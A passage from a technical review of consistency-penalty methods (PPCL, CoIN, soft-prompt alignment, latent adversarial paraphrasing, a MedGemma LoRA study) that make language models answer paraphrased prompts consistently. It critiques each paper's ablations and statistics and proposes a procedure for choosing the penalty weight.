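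They then altered the requests in three ways. They replaced words with sound-alikes to imitate speech-recognition errors (for example, "review all alarms" became "review aul alarms"), replaced words with synonyms from a dictionary, and used a language model to write paraphrases. They discarded any altered request that scored below 0.85 against the original on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

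Their method, PPCL, trains on each clean request together with one altered copy:

$$\text{loss} = a\,T_{\text{clean}} + b\,T_{\text{altered}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{JS}}$$

Here T_clean and T_altered are the cross-entropies on the clean and the altered request, and D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's two sets of next-token probabilities. Qiang and colleagues tuned the weights a, b and λ separately for each dataset.

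For sound-alikes and synonyms, D_JS is the average of the divergences at each position in the output. Substitutions leave the number of words unchanged, so the fifth label in each output belongs to the same word of the request. Paraphrases break this correspondence. In "tell me the weather this week", the date is words five and six, but in "whats the weather forecast for this week" it is words six and seven. A position-by-position comparison would penalise a model that labelled both correctly. For paraphrases, PPCL therefore averages the probabilities over the whole output before comparing them, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* does. This averaging can miss real errors, such as a date label on the wrong word.

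The table gives results on MASSIVE, a set of requests to Amazon's Alexa. Intent scores are accuracies, and slot scores are F1, which falls when the model misses labels or adds false ones. The drop is the share of the clean score that the model loses on altered requests.

| Alteration and task | Clean score, ordinary fine-tuning | Altered score, ordinary fine-tuning | Drop, ordinary fine-tuning | Drop, altered copies added | Drop, altered copies and penalty |
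|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alikes, intent | 89.2 | 74.3 | 16.7% | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Sound-alikes, slots | 79.4 | 47.0 | 40.8% | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| Synonyms, intent | 89.2 | 76.8 | 13.9% | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| Synonyms, slots | 80.8 | 72.9 | 9.7% | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Paraphrases, intent | 82.8 | 80.2 | 8.6% | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| Paraphrases, slots | 81.6 | 68.4 | 16.1% | 8.9% | 6.4% |

The 82.8 is probably a misprint for 87.8, which would match the published drop of 8.6%.

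The zero-weight control trains on the altered copies without the divergence term. On average, it recovered 46% of the lost intent accuracy and 49% of the lost slot score. Adding the divergence term raised these figures to 59% and 69%, so most of the recovery came from training on the extra wordings, and the penalty added a smaller but useful amount. Qiang and colleagues ran the same ablation on two other datasets, ATIS and SNIPS. Across all three datasets, the divergence term improved the score on altered inputs relative to the score on clean ones in all 18 comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny.

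The control may not match PPCL exactly, because PPCL trains an already fine-tuned model for two more epochs (passes over the training data), and Qiang and colleagues don't state whether the control had the same extra training.

The bigger problem is that the paper reports no clean scores after PPCL training. The relative drop shrinks whether the altered score rises or the clean score falls. For sound-alike intents, the 8.7% drop would also result if altered accuracy had stayed at 74.3% and clean accuracy had fallen from 89.2% to 81.4%. A fall that large is unlikely, but a loss of a point or two wouldn't be visible in these figures. The paper therefore provides good evidence that PPCL improves robustness, but doesn't show how much accuracy is lost on ordinary requests.

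One of the paper's examples of a repaired error is also questionable. The original request is "create an alarm for today at ten am", and the paraphrase is "set a reminder for today at ten am". The fine-tuned model classed the paraphrase as a calendar request, which seems reasonable. After PPCL training, the model classed it as an alarm, which the paper counts as a success. The model seems to have learned from a bad paraphrase to ignore a difference that matters to the user.

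The theorem of Yang, Dong and colleagues favours taking labels only from the originals and using the penalty for the altered copies. When Qiang and colleagues trained a model this way in another ablation, it recovered only 9% of the lost intent accuracy and 15% of the lost slot score, far less than with labels on the copies. This suggests that, for a language model, labels on the reworded prompts matter more than the penalty at ordinary weights. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's assumptions don't hold here.

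Qiang and colleagues also compared PPCL, which added 3,000 to 6,000 altered requests, with plain training on about 50,000 altered requests. PPCL did better in four of the table's six rows, tied in one and did worse on slot filling for paraphrases. That is the row where PPCL compares only averaged outputs, which may partly explain the worse result.

*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) found no benefit from a consistency loss on MASSIVE. It used SetFit, which trains a small sentence encoder to place sentences of the same class close together and then fits a classifier to the encoder's output. The experiment added three altered copies of each training example, made by swapping, deleting or repeating words, and penalised the model for classifying an example and its copy differently. Accuracy went from 91.6% to 90.9% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, both within noise. On a harder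 dataset with 20 classes, accuracy stayed at about 21.6%, but consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%.

According to the paper, the penalty has little to add because SetFit's own loss already groups paraphrases together. Cross-entropy similarly encourages consistency when a model trains on several wordings of an input. But the baseline was SetFit trained without the altered copies, rather than with the copies and a penalty weight of zero, so the slight drops in performance may come from copies that deleted an important word. The consistency loss was a side experiment in a paper about caching, which recommends leaving it out, so there was less incentive to find a benefit than in most of this literature.

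*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* reported a more favourable result the same year. It tested the penalty on MedGemma-4B, a generative medical model with 4 billion parameters. When asked "Is there pleural effusion?" about one X-ray, the model gave "yes" a probability above 99.9% (log-odds of 8.75). When asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray, it gave "yes" a probability of about 35%.

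The researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a set of added parameters about 0.1% the size of the model, with symmetric KL and cross-entropy on both wordings. The table compares the original model with the trained one on yes/no questions from two collections of chest X-rays.

| Dataset | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (158 questions) | 14.6% | 4.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% |
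| PadChest Balanced (250 questions) | 13.6% | 7.8% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

On MIMIC-CXR, the number of questions where the model's answer changed between the two wordings fell from 23 to 7, and the number of correct answers fell from 133 to 130. The loss of three correct answers isn't statistically significant, but 158 questions are too few to rule out a true loss of several percentage points. The gain on PadChest is some evidence against such a loss. The average gap in log-odds between the two wordings also fell, by about 80% on MIMIC-CXR and 68% on PadChest, so the model became more consistent even where its answer didn't change.

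These figures compare the trained model with the original MedGemma, so they combine the effects of the penalty and of training on labelled medical questions. The researchers were testing their own method. They first placed the adapter in layers 15 to 19 because they had found a feature in layer 17 that responds to how a question is phrased and can shift the answer. An adapter in the first layers (0 to 10) reduced the log-odds gap more, so where an inconsistency shows up in a network isn't a reliable guide to where to train.

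### Training a prefix and leaving the model unchanged

The clearest control with the penalty weight set to zero comes from a much smaller intervention, in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023). Models already fine-tuned to follow instructions did worse when an instruction was phrased in a way they hadn't seen in training. For the study, 36 graduate students in language processing wrote 319 new instructions for standard benchmarks. With Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, a familiar instruction for the wrong task worked better on average than a correct but unfamiliar one.

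Soft-prompt alignment places a few trainable vectors in front of the prompt. They fill positions in the input as words do, but don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the model's own parameters. The loss is cross-entropy plus a weighted KL divergence between the model's outputs under a reference instruction and its outputs under paraphrases written by GPT-4.

Sun and colleagues trained either the vectors alone or the full model, with and without the KL term. The table gives accuracy first without the term, then with it. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and BBL is a selection of varied tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark.

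| Model and what they trained | Benchmark | Familiar instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B, vectors only | MMLU | 48.1 → 48.1 | 47.6 → 47.9 |
| Flan-T5-3B, vectors only | BBL | 55.9 → 55.9 | 52.1 → 53.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, vectors only | MMLU | 42.1 → 42.4 | 40.0 → 41.8 |
| Alpaca-7B, vectors only | BBL | 47.5 → 47.9 | 43.0 → 46.6 |
| Flan-T5-3B, full model | MMLU | 39.4 → 41.8 | 40.1 → 43.6 |
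| Flan-T5-3B, full model | BBL | 48.2 → 47.7 | 42.3 → 43.1 |
| Alpaca-7B, full model | MMLU | 40.3 → 39.7 | 39.1 → 40.2 |
| Alpaca-7B, full model | BBL | 44.4 → 45.6 | 42.1 → 42.8 |

The penalty raised accuracy on new instructions in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.6 points. Accuracy on familiar instructions never fell when the researchers trained only the vectors, but when they trained the full model, it rose twice and fell slightly twice. The vectors had almost no effect without the KL term, so the gain here comes from the penalty.

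Training the full model lowered Flan-T5's score by about 8 to 10 points, presumably because the training set was small (986 sampled examples and their paraphrases). Adding the KL term recovered only part of that drop. A developer who compared only the two full-model runs might conclude that the penalty was a success and miss that the model did better with no fine-tuning at all.

The gains are also uneven across tasks. For Flan-T5, accuracy rose by 4.2 points on the yes/no tasks in BBL, but by only 0.3 and 0.4 points on the other two types of task. Sun and colleagues, who were testing their own method, describe the improvement as consistent but modest, which is fair.

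### Penalties on hidden states

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, compared activations instead of outputs. Their method, CoIN, takes the hidden state of the last token, a list of numbers that the network computes just before it predicts the next word. It pulls this hidden state towards that of the same example under a reworded instruction, and pushes it away from the hidden states of other examples. For a hidden state h, its reworded partner h⁺ and the other examples h⁻ⱼ, the loss is

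$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h,\,h^-_j)/\tau}}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and τ is a constant that Yan and colleagues set to 0.05. With only one other example, the loss is 0.127 nats if the similarity is 0.9 with the reworded partner and 0.8 with the other example, and 0.693 nats if the two similarities are equal. The full training loss is the usual cross-entropy plus this term multiplied by a weight.

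Unlike a plain consistency penalty, the contrastive penalty also pushes apart the hidden states of different prompts. A model that produced the same hidden state for every prompt would still have a contrastive loss of 0.693 nats with one other example, and a higher loss with more examples, so the penalty by itself discourages this kind of collapse.

When Yan and colleagues trained the model to push away examples from different tasks, which it could already tell apart, robustness improved only a little. They therefore used examples with the same instruction but a different input and answer.

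Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on about 52,000 examples from 25 datasets, each with its instruction worded in two ways. The control model was trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but with cross-entropy loss only. They then tested all the models on ten language-understanding datasets, using instructions not in the training data.

| Test instructions | Alpaca before training | Cross-entropy only | CoIN |
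|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 52.0% | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| Typing errors | 46.3% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Word substitutions | 45.0% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| Random characters appended | 50.4% | 65.8% | 68.8% |
| Paraphrases | 52.7% | 67.9% | 69.4% |

CoIN improved accuracy in every row, including by 1.9 points on unaltered instructions. The average gain is 2.5 points in the paper's abstract but 2.9 across the five rows. The spread of scores across instructions and datasets also narrowed a little in every group. The gain was largest on word substitutions and smallest on paraphrases, even though all the training pairs were rewordings.

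This is the strongest evidence that a penalty can improve accuracy, and it has a proper zero-weight control. But the control removes the pull and the push together. The push teaches the model to separate inputs of the same task that have different answers, which could raise accuracy even if it did nothing for consistency. The weak results with easy examples are consistent with this, as are the differences between tasks. Accuracy rose by about 6 points on judging grammar and 5 on recognising paraphrases, but by less than 2 on sentiment and on inference between sentences. Yan and colleagues, who were testing their own method, suggest that the first two tasks benefit directly from grouping similar inputs and separating different ones. If so, part of the gain comes from better classification in general, and a penalty without the push might not produce it.

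### Open-ended answers and the worst wording

Most of these experiments have a fixed set of right answers. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, tested open-ended replies, where a change of wording can make an answer worse without making it plainly wrong. Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, doesn't use written paraphrases. They had found that the rewording that hurts a model's reply most tends to have a hidden state far from that of the original question, though the correlation was moderate (0.36). So they look for a change δ to the hidden state that is as large as possible while keeping the loss on the target answer almost the same:

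$$\max_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \varepsilon$$

J₀ is the cross-entropy without the change δ, J_δ is the cross-entropy with it, and ε is a small tolerance. The limit is meant to preserve the meaning of the question. The program then freezes δ and trains the model to give the target answer despite it. Ordinary fine-tuning steps alternate with these adversarial ones.

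This isn't strictly a consistency penalty, because the loss never compares two outputs. Like data augmentation, it trains on altered inputs, but it creates the alterations inside the network. The limit may also make the search exclude the wordings that matter most, because a paraphrase that ruins a model's reply presumably raises the loss on a good answer by more than ε.

Fu and Barez included a consistency penalty among their baselines, adapted from a label-free method by Zhou and colleagues. The penalty trains the model's response to a paraphrase to match its response to the original. They also trained on the same 10,000 paraphrases without the penalty, which gives an approximate control for a penalty weight of zero. They tested on 100 questions with ten paraphrases each, but used only 40 of these questions for the 13-billion-parameter model. The table shows the win rate, which is how often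 GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4.

| Model | Training | Original wording | Average wording | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.1% | 15.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | Paraphrases added | 11.5% | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | Consistency penalty | 10.8% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 12.6% | 15.5% | 2.0% |
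| Mistral 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.9% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Paraphrases added | 9.7% | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Consistency penalty | 8.7% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 11.1% | 14.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.5% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2 13B | Paraphrases added | 8.4% | 13.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | Consistency penalty | 14.8% | 13.0% | 1.4% |
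| Llama-2 13B | Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 13.3% | 14.1% | 4.0% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the consistency penalty raised the worst-case win rate and lowered the average win rate for all three models, which is consistent with a trade-off between agreement and quality. Compared with adding paraphrases without the penalty, it lowered the average by 2.1, 1.9 and 0.4 points and improved the worst case only for Llama-3. Latent adversarial paraphrasing had the highest average of the four training methods for every model.

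Most of these differences are smaller than the noise. With 100 questions, a win rate of 15% has a standard error of up to about 3.6 points. The paper also reports two different average win rates for the same method on Llama-3, 15.5% in one table and 17.9% in another. That 2.4-point gap is larger than any difference between the method and ordinary fine-tuning in the table above. Fu and Barez were also testing their own method, so they had less reason to tune the consistency baseline carefully.

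Neither the consistency penalty nor latent adversarial paraphrasing changed average accuracy much on six standard multiple-choice benchmarks. Llama-3 averaged 59.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, 60.2% with the penalty and 60.4% with latent adversarial paraphrasing. Mistral averaged 58.7%, 58.3% and 58.4%, respectively. Multiple-choice accuracy can stay the same while open-ended answers get worse, so a developer of a chat model should test both.

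## How the weight is chosen, and what happens at zero

Most of the results so far are for a single penalty weight λ. A loss of accuracy at that weight might disappear at a smaller one, and a penalty that seems useless might just be too weak. To interpret these results, we need to know how the researchers chose the weight and what they compared the trained model with.

### Why a weight doesn't carry over between papers

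Some papers add the task losses of two related prompts, and others average them. In the worked example, the two cross-entropies sum to about 0.8 nats and average about 0.4. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so a consistency weight of 1 with the sum is equivalent to a weight of 0.5 with the average. *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the sum, so its weight of 5 for machine translation is equivalent to 2.5 with the average.

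Answer length can have a larger effect. The cross-entropy of a 20-token answer is 20 times as large when summed over tokens as when averaged. If a developer sums the task loss over tokens but averages the divergence, the penalty counts for much less on long answers than on short ones.

Divergences also differ in scale. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small gap between two distributions. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, which halves the gap, so symmetric KL is about 4 times as large. The ratio rises for larger gaps, to about 7 for the probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 compared earlier. Averaging the output over all tokens before comparing, as PPCL does for paraphrases, shrinks the penalty further because it removes differences in token order.

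Finally, some papers put the number on the task loss, so that a larger value means a weaker penalty. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* does this. If μ is its published number, T₁ and T₂ are the task losses on the two wordings, T̄ is their average and C is the divergence, then

$$C + \mu\,(T_1 + T_2) \;=\; 2\mu\Big(\bar T + \frac{1}{2\mu}\,C\Big)$$

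The researchers set μ to 1 and describe this as equal weighting. On the average-loss scale, it is a penalty weight of 0.5.

The table converts the published values. The last column multiplies weights on symmetric KL by four, which is accurate only for small disagreements.

| Method and task | Published value | λ beside the average task loss | Rough Jensen–Shannon equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Drop, translation | 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
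| R-Drop, language understanding | 0.1, 0.5 or 1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 2 |
| R-Drop, summarisation | 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| R-Drop, language modelling | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| R-Drop, image classification | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| MedGemma study | 1, on the task loss | 0.5 | 2 |
| PPCL, as run in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CoIN | 1,000, as an upper limit | varies during training | not comparable |

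After conversion, every value except the one for translation lies between 0.2 and 2. This may reflect a habit of trying numbers near 1 as much as where the best values lie. The table omits the original PPCL paper because Qiang and colleagues published neither the weights they chose nor the ranges they searched, so anyone who wants to use the method has to repeat the search.

### Grid search

Most researchers choose the weight by grid search, training once at each of several values and keeping the one with the best score. For the language-understanding tasks, Liang and colleagues chose among 0.1, 0.5 and 1 separately for each setting. They report results on the standard development sets, and if they also chose the weight on those sets, the reported gain of about one point is somewhat too high. If all three weights worked equally well and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of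 0.5 points, the best of three runs would score, on average, about 0.4 points above the true mean. The baseline gets no such increase because it has no weight to tune.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a University of Potsdam master's thesis that compares several methods, had to retune PPCL. It tried weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on Llama3.2-1B, training for 2,000 steps with each, and selected 1. It then used that weight for all four models in the comparison, two of which have 8 billion parameters.

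This is a reasonable shortcut, but PPCL may not have run at its best weight. The grid is coarse, so the best value could be 0.3 or 3. The search probably covered less than half of a full training run. It also used a learning rate (the size of each parameter update) of 5 × 10⁻⁵, while PPCL's final run on the same model used 3 × 10⁻⁵. On the other models, the selected learning rate varied tenfold, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, so the best penalty weight may also vary between models. For CoIN, the thesis kept the published value of 1,000 without a search.

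### Changing the weight during training

A developer can also start with a weight near zero and raise it gradually. Laine and Aila did this in their early work on images, with the schedule

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_{\max}\, e^{-5(1-t)^2}$$

where t rises from 0 to 1 over the first 80 epochs. The weight starts at under 1% of its maximum and is still only 29% of it halfway through. They found that if the weight rose too quickly, the network got stuck in a solution that didn't classify the images in any useful way. Their networks started from random parameters, so early agreement was agreement between meaningless outputs. A pretrained model starts with useful answers, which should make a ramp-up less important. The common practice of raising the learning rate gradually is no substitute, because it scales both parts of the loss equally.

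Liang and colleagues tried applying the penalty only every second, fifth or tenth step to save computation. Training converged faster, but the model soon overfitted, and its translations got worse as the gaps between penalised steps grew.

### Capping the penalty relative to the task loss

CoIN's weight of 1,000 looks enormous beside the others, but it is only an upper limit. Yan and colleagues found that too large a contrastive loss damaged the model's ability to generate text, so they scale that loss to the size of the task loss. If T is the current cross-entropy and C the contrastive loss, the weight at each step is

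$$\lambda_{\text{step}} = \min\!\Big(\lambda,\ \frac{T}{C}\Big)$$

The formula printed in their paper takes a maximum, but the text describes λ as an upper bound, which requires a minimum.

Suppose the cross-entropy is 0.5 nats. If the contrastive loss is 0.1, the weight is 5 and the penalty adds 0.5 to the total. If the contrastive loss is 0.001, the weight is 500 and the penalty still adds 0.5. The limit of 1,000 takes effect only when the contrastive loss falls below 0.0005. The penalty then adds less than the cross-entropy, and its share of the total shrinks as the contrastive loss falls further.

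This changes how the penalty behaves late in training. The program treats the ratio T/C as a constant when it computes gradients, so the penalty's gradient is T∇C/C. Once the model separates the examples well, C shrinks exponentially as the gap in similarity widens, and an ordinary penalty's gradient would shrink with it. Dividing by C cancels this effect, so the scaled penalty's gradient on the hidden states stays just as large for a given task loss. The limit λ determines when the gradient starts to shrink, and with a very high limit it hardly shrinks at all.

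### Limiting the loss of accuracy

A developer who cares about accuracy could set a limit on the task loss and let that determine the weight. Liang and colleagues also describe their objective as a constrained problem, but they limit the divergence instead, minimising the task loss subject to an average divergence of at most ε. This is closely related to minimising T + λC, where T is the task loss, C is the average divergence and λ is the weight. If a solution minimises that sum and has a divergence of C*, any solution with a lower task loss must have a divergence above C*, because otherwise it would have a lower sum. In practice, Liang and colleagues set the weight and never choose an ε.

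The version that limits accuracy loss would be

$$\min_\theta\; C(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T(\theta) \le T_0 + \delta$$

where T₀ is the task loss of a model trained without the penalty and δ is the permitted increase. A program could enforce this by raising the penalty weight while the task loss is within the limit and lowering it when the task loss is above. But a limit on cross-entropy isn't a limit on accuracy, which can improve while the loss gets worse. The simpler option is to run a grid search, measure accuracy on held-out questions at each weight, and reject the weights that cost too much.

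### Three meanings of "zero"

A paper's model "without the penalty" may be the original model before fine-tuning, a model fine-tuned on one wording of each example, or a model fine-tuned on all the related prompts with the penalty switched off. Only a comparison with the last isolates the effect of the penalty.

The measured gain can depend heavily on the baseline. On instructions with substituted words, CoIN scores 22.5 points higher than the original Alpaca, but only 4.4 points higher than a model trained on the same data with cross-entropy alone.

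A model fine-tuned on one wording is a better baseline than the original model, but it can still be misleading. Qiang and colleagues report results at all three stages for paraphrased requests from ATIS, a set of flight enquiries, and SNIPS, a set of commands for a home voice assistant. The figures are the share of the clean score that the model loses on paraphrases.

| Dataset and task | One wording only | Paraphrases added | Paraphrases and penalty |
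|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, intents | 7.9% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| ATIS, slots | 14.0% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| SNIPS, intents | 8.4% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| SNIPS, slots | 41.1% | 29.0% | 28.5% |

Compared with training on one wording, PPCL shrinks the drop in slot-filling performance by 10.8 points on ATIS and 12.6 on SNIPS. The penalty accounts for 5.8 of those points on ATIS but only 0.5 on SNIPS. The paraphrases account for the rest.

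A run with the penalty switched off may also differ from the penalised run in other settings. The Potsdam thesis includes a run that puts all the wordings of an example in one batch, as PPCL does, but uses only cross-entropy. This would be an exact zero-weight control if the learning rates matched, but the thesis tuned them separately, and they are the same only for Qwen3-8B. Separate tuning is fair because each method gets a learning rate that suits it, although where the rates differ, any difference between the runs includes their effect. R-Drop passes every example through the network twice per step, so Liang and colleagues also trained the baseline with a doubled batch, and found that R-Drop still did much better.

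### What the sweeps look like

Testing several penalty weights reveals more than comparing one weight with zero. Liang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model at five weights. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Published weight | λ beside the average task loss | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34.64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 36.05 |
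| 3 | 1.5 | 36.85 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 37.25 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 37.20 |
| 10 | 5 | 36.95 |

The smallest weight gives more than half the total gain. After that, the curve flattens, and the largest weight scores only 0.3 points below the best. Liang and colleagues conclude that the right weight depends on how easily a model overfits, which depends on the sizes of the model and the dataset. The baseline in this experiment overfitted quickly.

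This sweep is of limited use for our purpose because the researchers trained the model from scratch, and the penalty compared two passes over the same sentence, not two wordings. They also didn't measure consistency at each weight, so the curve only shows that adding some penalty improved quality.

In the most informative sweep for language models, Yan and colleagues varied CoIN's upper limit from 1 to 100 million and tested each model on altered instructions. Each cell gives accuracy, with the standard deviation of the scores across instructions and datasets in brackets. The first row shows the model trained on the same data with cross-entropy only.

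| Upper limit λ | Typing errors | Word substitutions | Random characters appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% (11.7) | 63.1% (12.6) | 65.8% (13.9) |
| 1 | 65.2% (11.8) | 63.0% (13.0) | 66.0% (14.2) |
| 10 | 66.3% (10.7) | 64.3% (12.0) | 67.2% (13.0) |
| 100 | 68.6% (10.6) | 65.9% (11.5) | 68.8% (12.1) |
| 1,000 | 69.4% (9.8) | 67.5% (10.5) | 68.8% (11.4) |
| 10,000 | 68.5% (10.0) | 67.4% (10.1) | 69.1% (12.1) |
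| 100,000,000 | 65.0% (11.6) | 64.1% (11.4) | 67.5% (12.9) |

At a limit of 1, the penalty has no visible effect. Accuracy then rises and the spread narrows until the limit reaches about 1,000 to 10,000. By 100 million, accuracy has fallen most of the way back to its level without the penalty, and the spread has widened again. Accuracy and consistency therefore improve together up to the peak and are both worse well beyond it, and no stretch of the curve shows a steady trade-off between them.

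This is compatible with the theorem that a larger weight never increases disagreement on the training data, because the table reports scores on new instructions. The spread is also an imperfect measure of consistency, because it includes differences in difficulty between datasets.

The highest limit, 100 million, affects tasks unevenly. With typing errors in the instructions, raising the limit from 1,000 to 100 million cut accuracy on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, from 72.4% to 46.2%. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 80.3%. An average over tasks can therefore hide a serious failure on one of them. The model still worked at 100 million, which is further evidence that λ is a cap, because an ordinary weight that large would have swamped the task loss.

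Yan and colleagues chose a weight of 1,000 using the same test results that they report as their main finding, which favours their method. The bias is probably small, since a weight of 10,000 gives nearly the same average.

In the image experiments described earlier, accuracy rose and then fell in the same way in the CIFAR-100 sweep, but TRADES on CIFAR-10 lost accuracy at every step.

### The MedGemma study: training with and without the task loss

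The MedGemma study tested the opposite extreme, where the penalty is the whole loss. It sampled 500 pairs of yes/no questions about chest X-rays, each pair with a question and a paraphrase that had the same known answer. It trained the adapter for three epochs in batches of eight, or about 190 updates. The penalty was the symmetric KL divergence between the two wordings' probabilities for "Yes" and "No", ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.

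They first trained on the penalty alone, expecting the model to settle on correct answers as it became more consistent, but within one epoch it answered "Yes" to every question regardless of the image. Accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the share of questions for which "Yes" is correct. Any constant answer makes the penalty zero, so the loss did not penalize this behavior. If this run used the same batch size as the later ones, the collapse took about 60 updates.

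The researchers then added the cross-entropy on both wordings, and the collapse did not recur. The correct answer was "Yes" for 79 of the 158 test questions, and the trained model answered "Yes" 76 times and "No" 82 times. These counts don't quite fit the reported accuracy. A shortfall of three "Yes" answers requires an odd number of errors, but 130 correct answers leave 28 errors. At least one figure is slightly wrong, though not by enough to affect the conclusion about collapse.

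As the earlier table shows, training with both terms lowered the flip rate on both test sets, while accuracy fell by 1.9 points on MIMIC-CXR and rose by 3.0 on PadChest, a Spanish collection not used in training. After training, the PadChest flip rate was 7.8% and accuracy was 69.4%, which would be fractional counts of 19.5 and 173.5 out of 250 questions. These figures may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't explain them.

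The paper describes accuracy on MIMIC-CXR as stable (p = 0.66), but 158 questions are too few to establish that. If we treat the scores before and after training as independent samples, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −10 to +6 points, and the interval for the fall in the flip rate runs from 4 to 16 points. The test set was therefore large enough to show that consistency improved, but too small to rule out a loss of accuracy five times as large as the one observed.

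The two models answered the same questions, so a paired analysis would be better. That requires knowing how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, but the paper gives only the net loss of three. If those counts were nine and six, the interval would be about −7 to +3 points. For PadChest, the unpaired interval is −5 to +11. Averaging the two datasets gives a change of about +0.5 points, with an interval of −5 to +6. These results show no sign of a large loss, but a loss of two or three points is quite possible.

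The more important gap is that neither the main text nor the appendix includes a control run with cross-entropy on both wordings and no penalty. Cross-entropy on two wordings already favours agreement, so it could account for much of the drop in flips. At about 190 updates, the control would have taken little compute.

The evidence for the chosen weight is also weak. In preliminary runs, a larger weight on the task loss reduced the gain in consistency, and a smaller one risked partial collapse, but the researchers didn't publish figures from these runs. They also compared different positions for the adapter on a validation set of 355 questions. All the positions they tried eliminated flips there, but 4.4% of the test questions and 7.8% of those from PadChest still flipped, so a validation set can evidently overstate a model's consistency. The comparison measured only the gap in log-odds,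 so it can't show whether the position with the smallest gap also reduced accuracy.

### A procedure for choosing λ

The evidence supports the following procedure for a developer with labelled data and several wordings of each example.

1. Average the task loss over both prompts and tokens, and average the divergence in the same way. Put λ on the divergence, and record the two parts separately during training.

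2. Train the zero-weight control first, on the same related prompts and in the same batches, and tune its learning rate. If this run is already consistent enough, stop here.

3. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, try weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. With symmetric KL, divide these by four. Finer steps aren't worth the computing, because the published curves are flat near their peaks. In the translation sweep, every weight from 3 to 10 came within 0.4 BLEU of the best.

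4. In each run, track how often the model gives each answer, starting within the first few dozen updates. If one answer takes over, lower the weight or raise it gradually from zero. Don't remove the task loss.

5. Decide on the permitted loss of accuracy before looking at the results, and measure it against the zero-weight control on both original and reworded questions. Check each task separately. Use a paired comparison with enough questions. If one answer in ten changes between the two models, 158 questions give a margin of error of about 5 points, and a margin of 2 points takes nearly 1,000.

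6. Among the weights that stay within the limit, choose the one with the lowest flip rate. If several are too close to separate, choose the smallest. Zero is one of the candidates.

7. Repeat the chosen run and the control with different random seeds, and report both on test questions that played no part in the search. After changing the model, the learning rate or the source of the paraphrases, test the neighbouring weights again.

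## Experiments that use the model's own answers instead of labels

Choosing a weight by the procedure above requires questions with known answers, which are expensive to collect. Unlabelled questions are cheap, and a program doesn't need the right answer to check whether a model answers two wordings of a question the same way.

Agreement also carries some information about correctness. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gets it right with probability 0.6 under each wording, independently. The majority answer over five wordings is then right 68% of the time. But if the model is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Training on agreement therefore tends to strengthen whatever answer the model already leans towards. In practice, the model makes many of the same errors across wordings, which makes both effects smaller. *Scaling Large Reasoning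 Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of training methods that need few or no human labels, also notes that consensus provides a training signal but does not independently guarantee that the answer is correct.

Without a task loss on true answers, the model can settle on a wrong or constant answer. To prevent this, researchers limit how much training can change the model, stop training early, or train only on answers they have some reason to trust. Several also use a few labels.

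### Swarm distillation

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained on agreement alone. Their method, swarm distillation, takes an unlabelled example and picks two templates at random. It treats the model's output under the first template as a fixed target and trains the model to match it under the second:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j} \sum_y \hat q_i(y)\, \log p_j(y)$$

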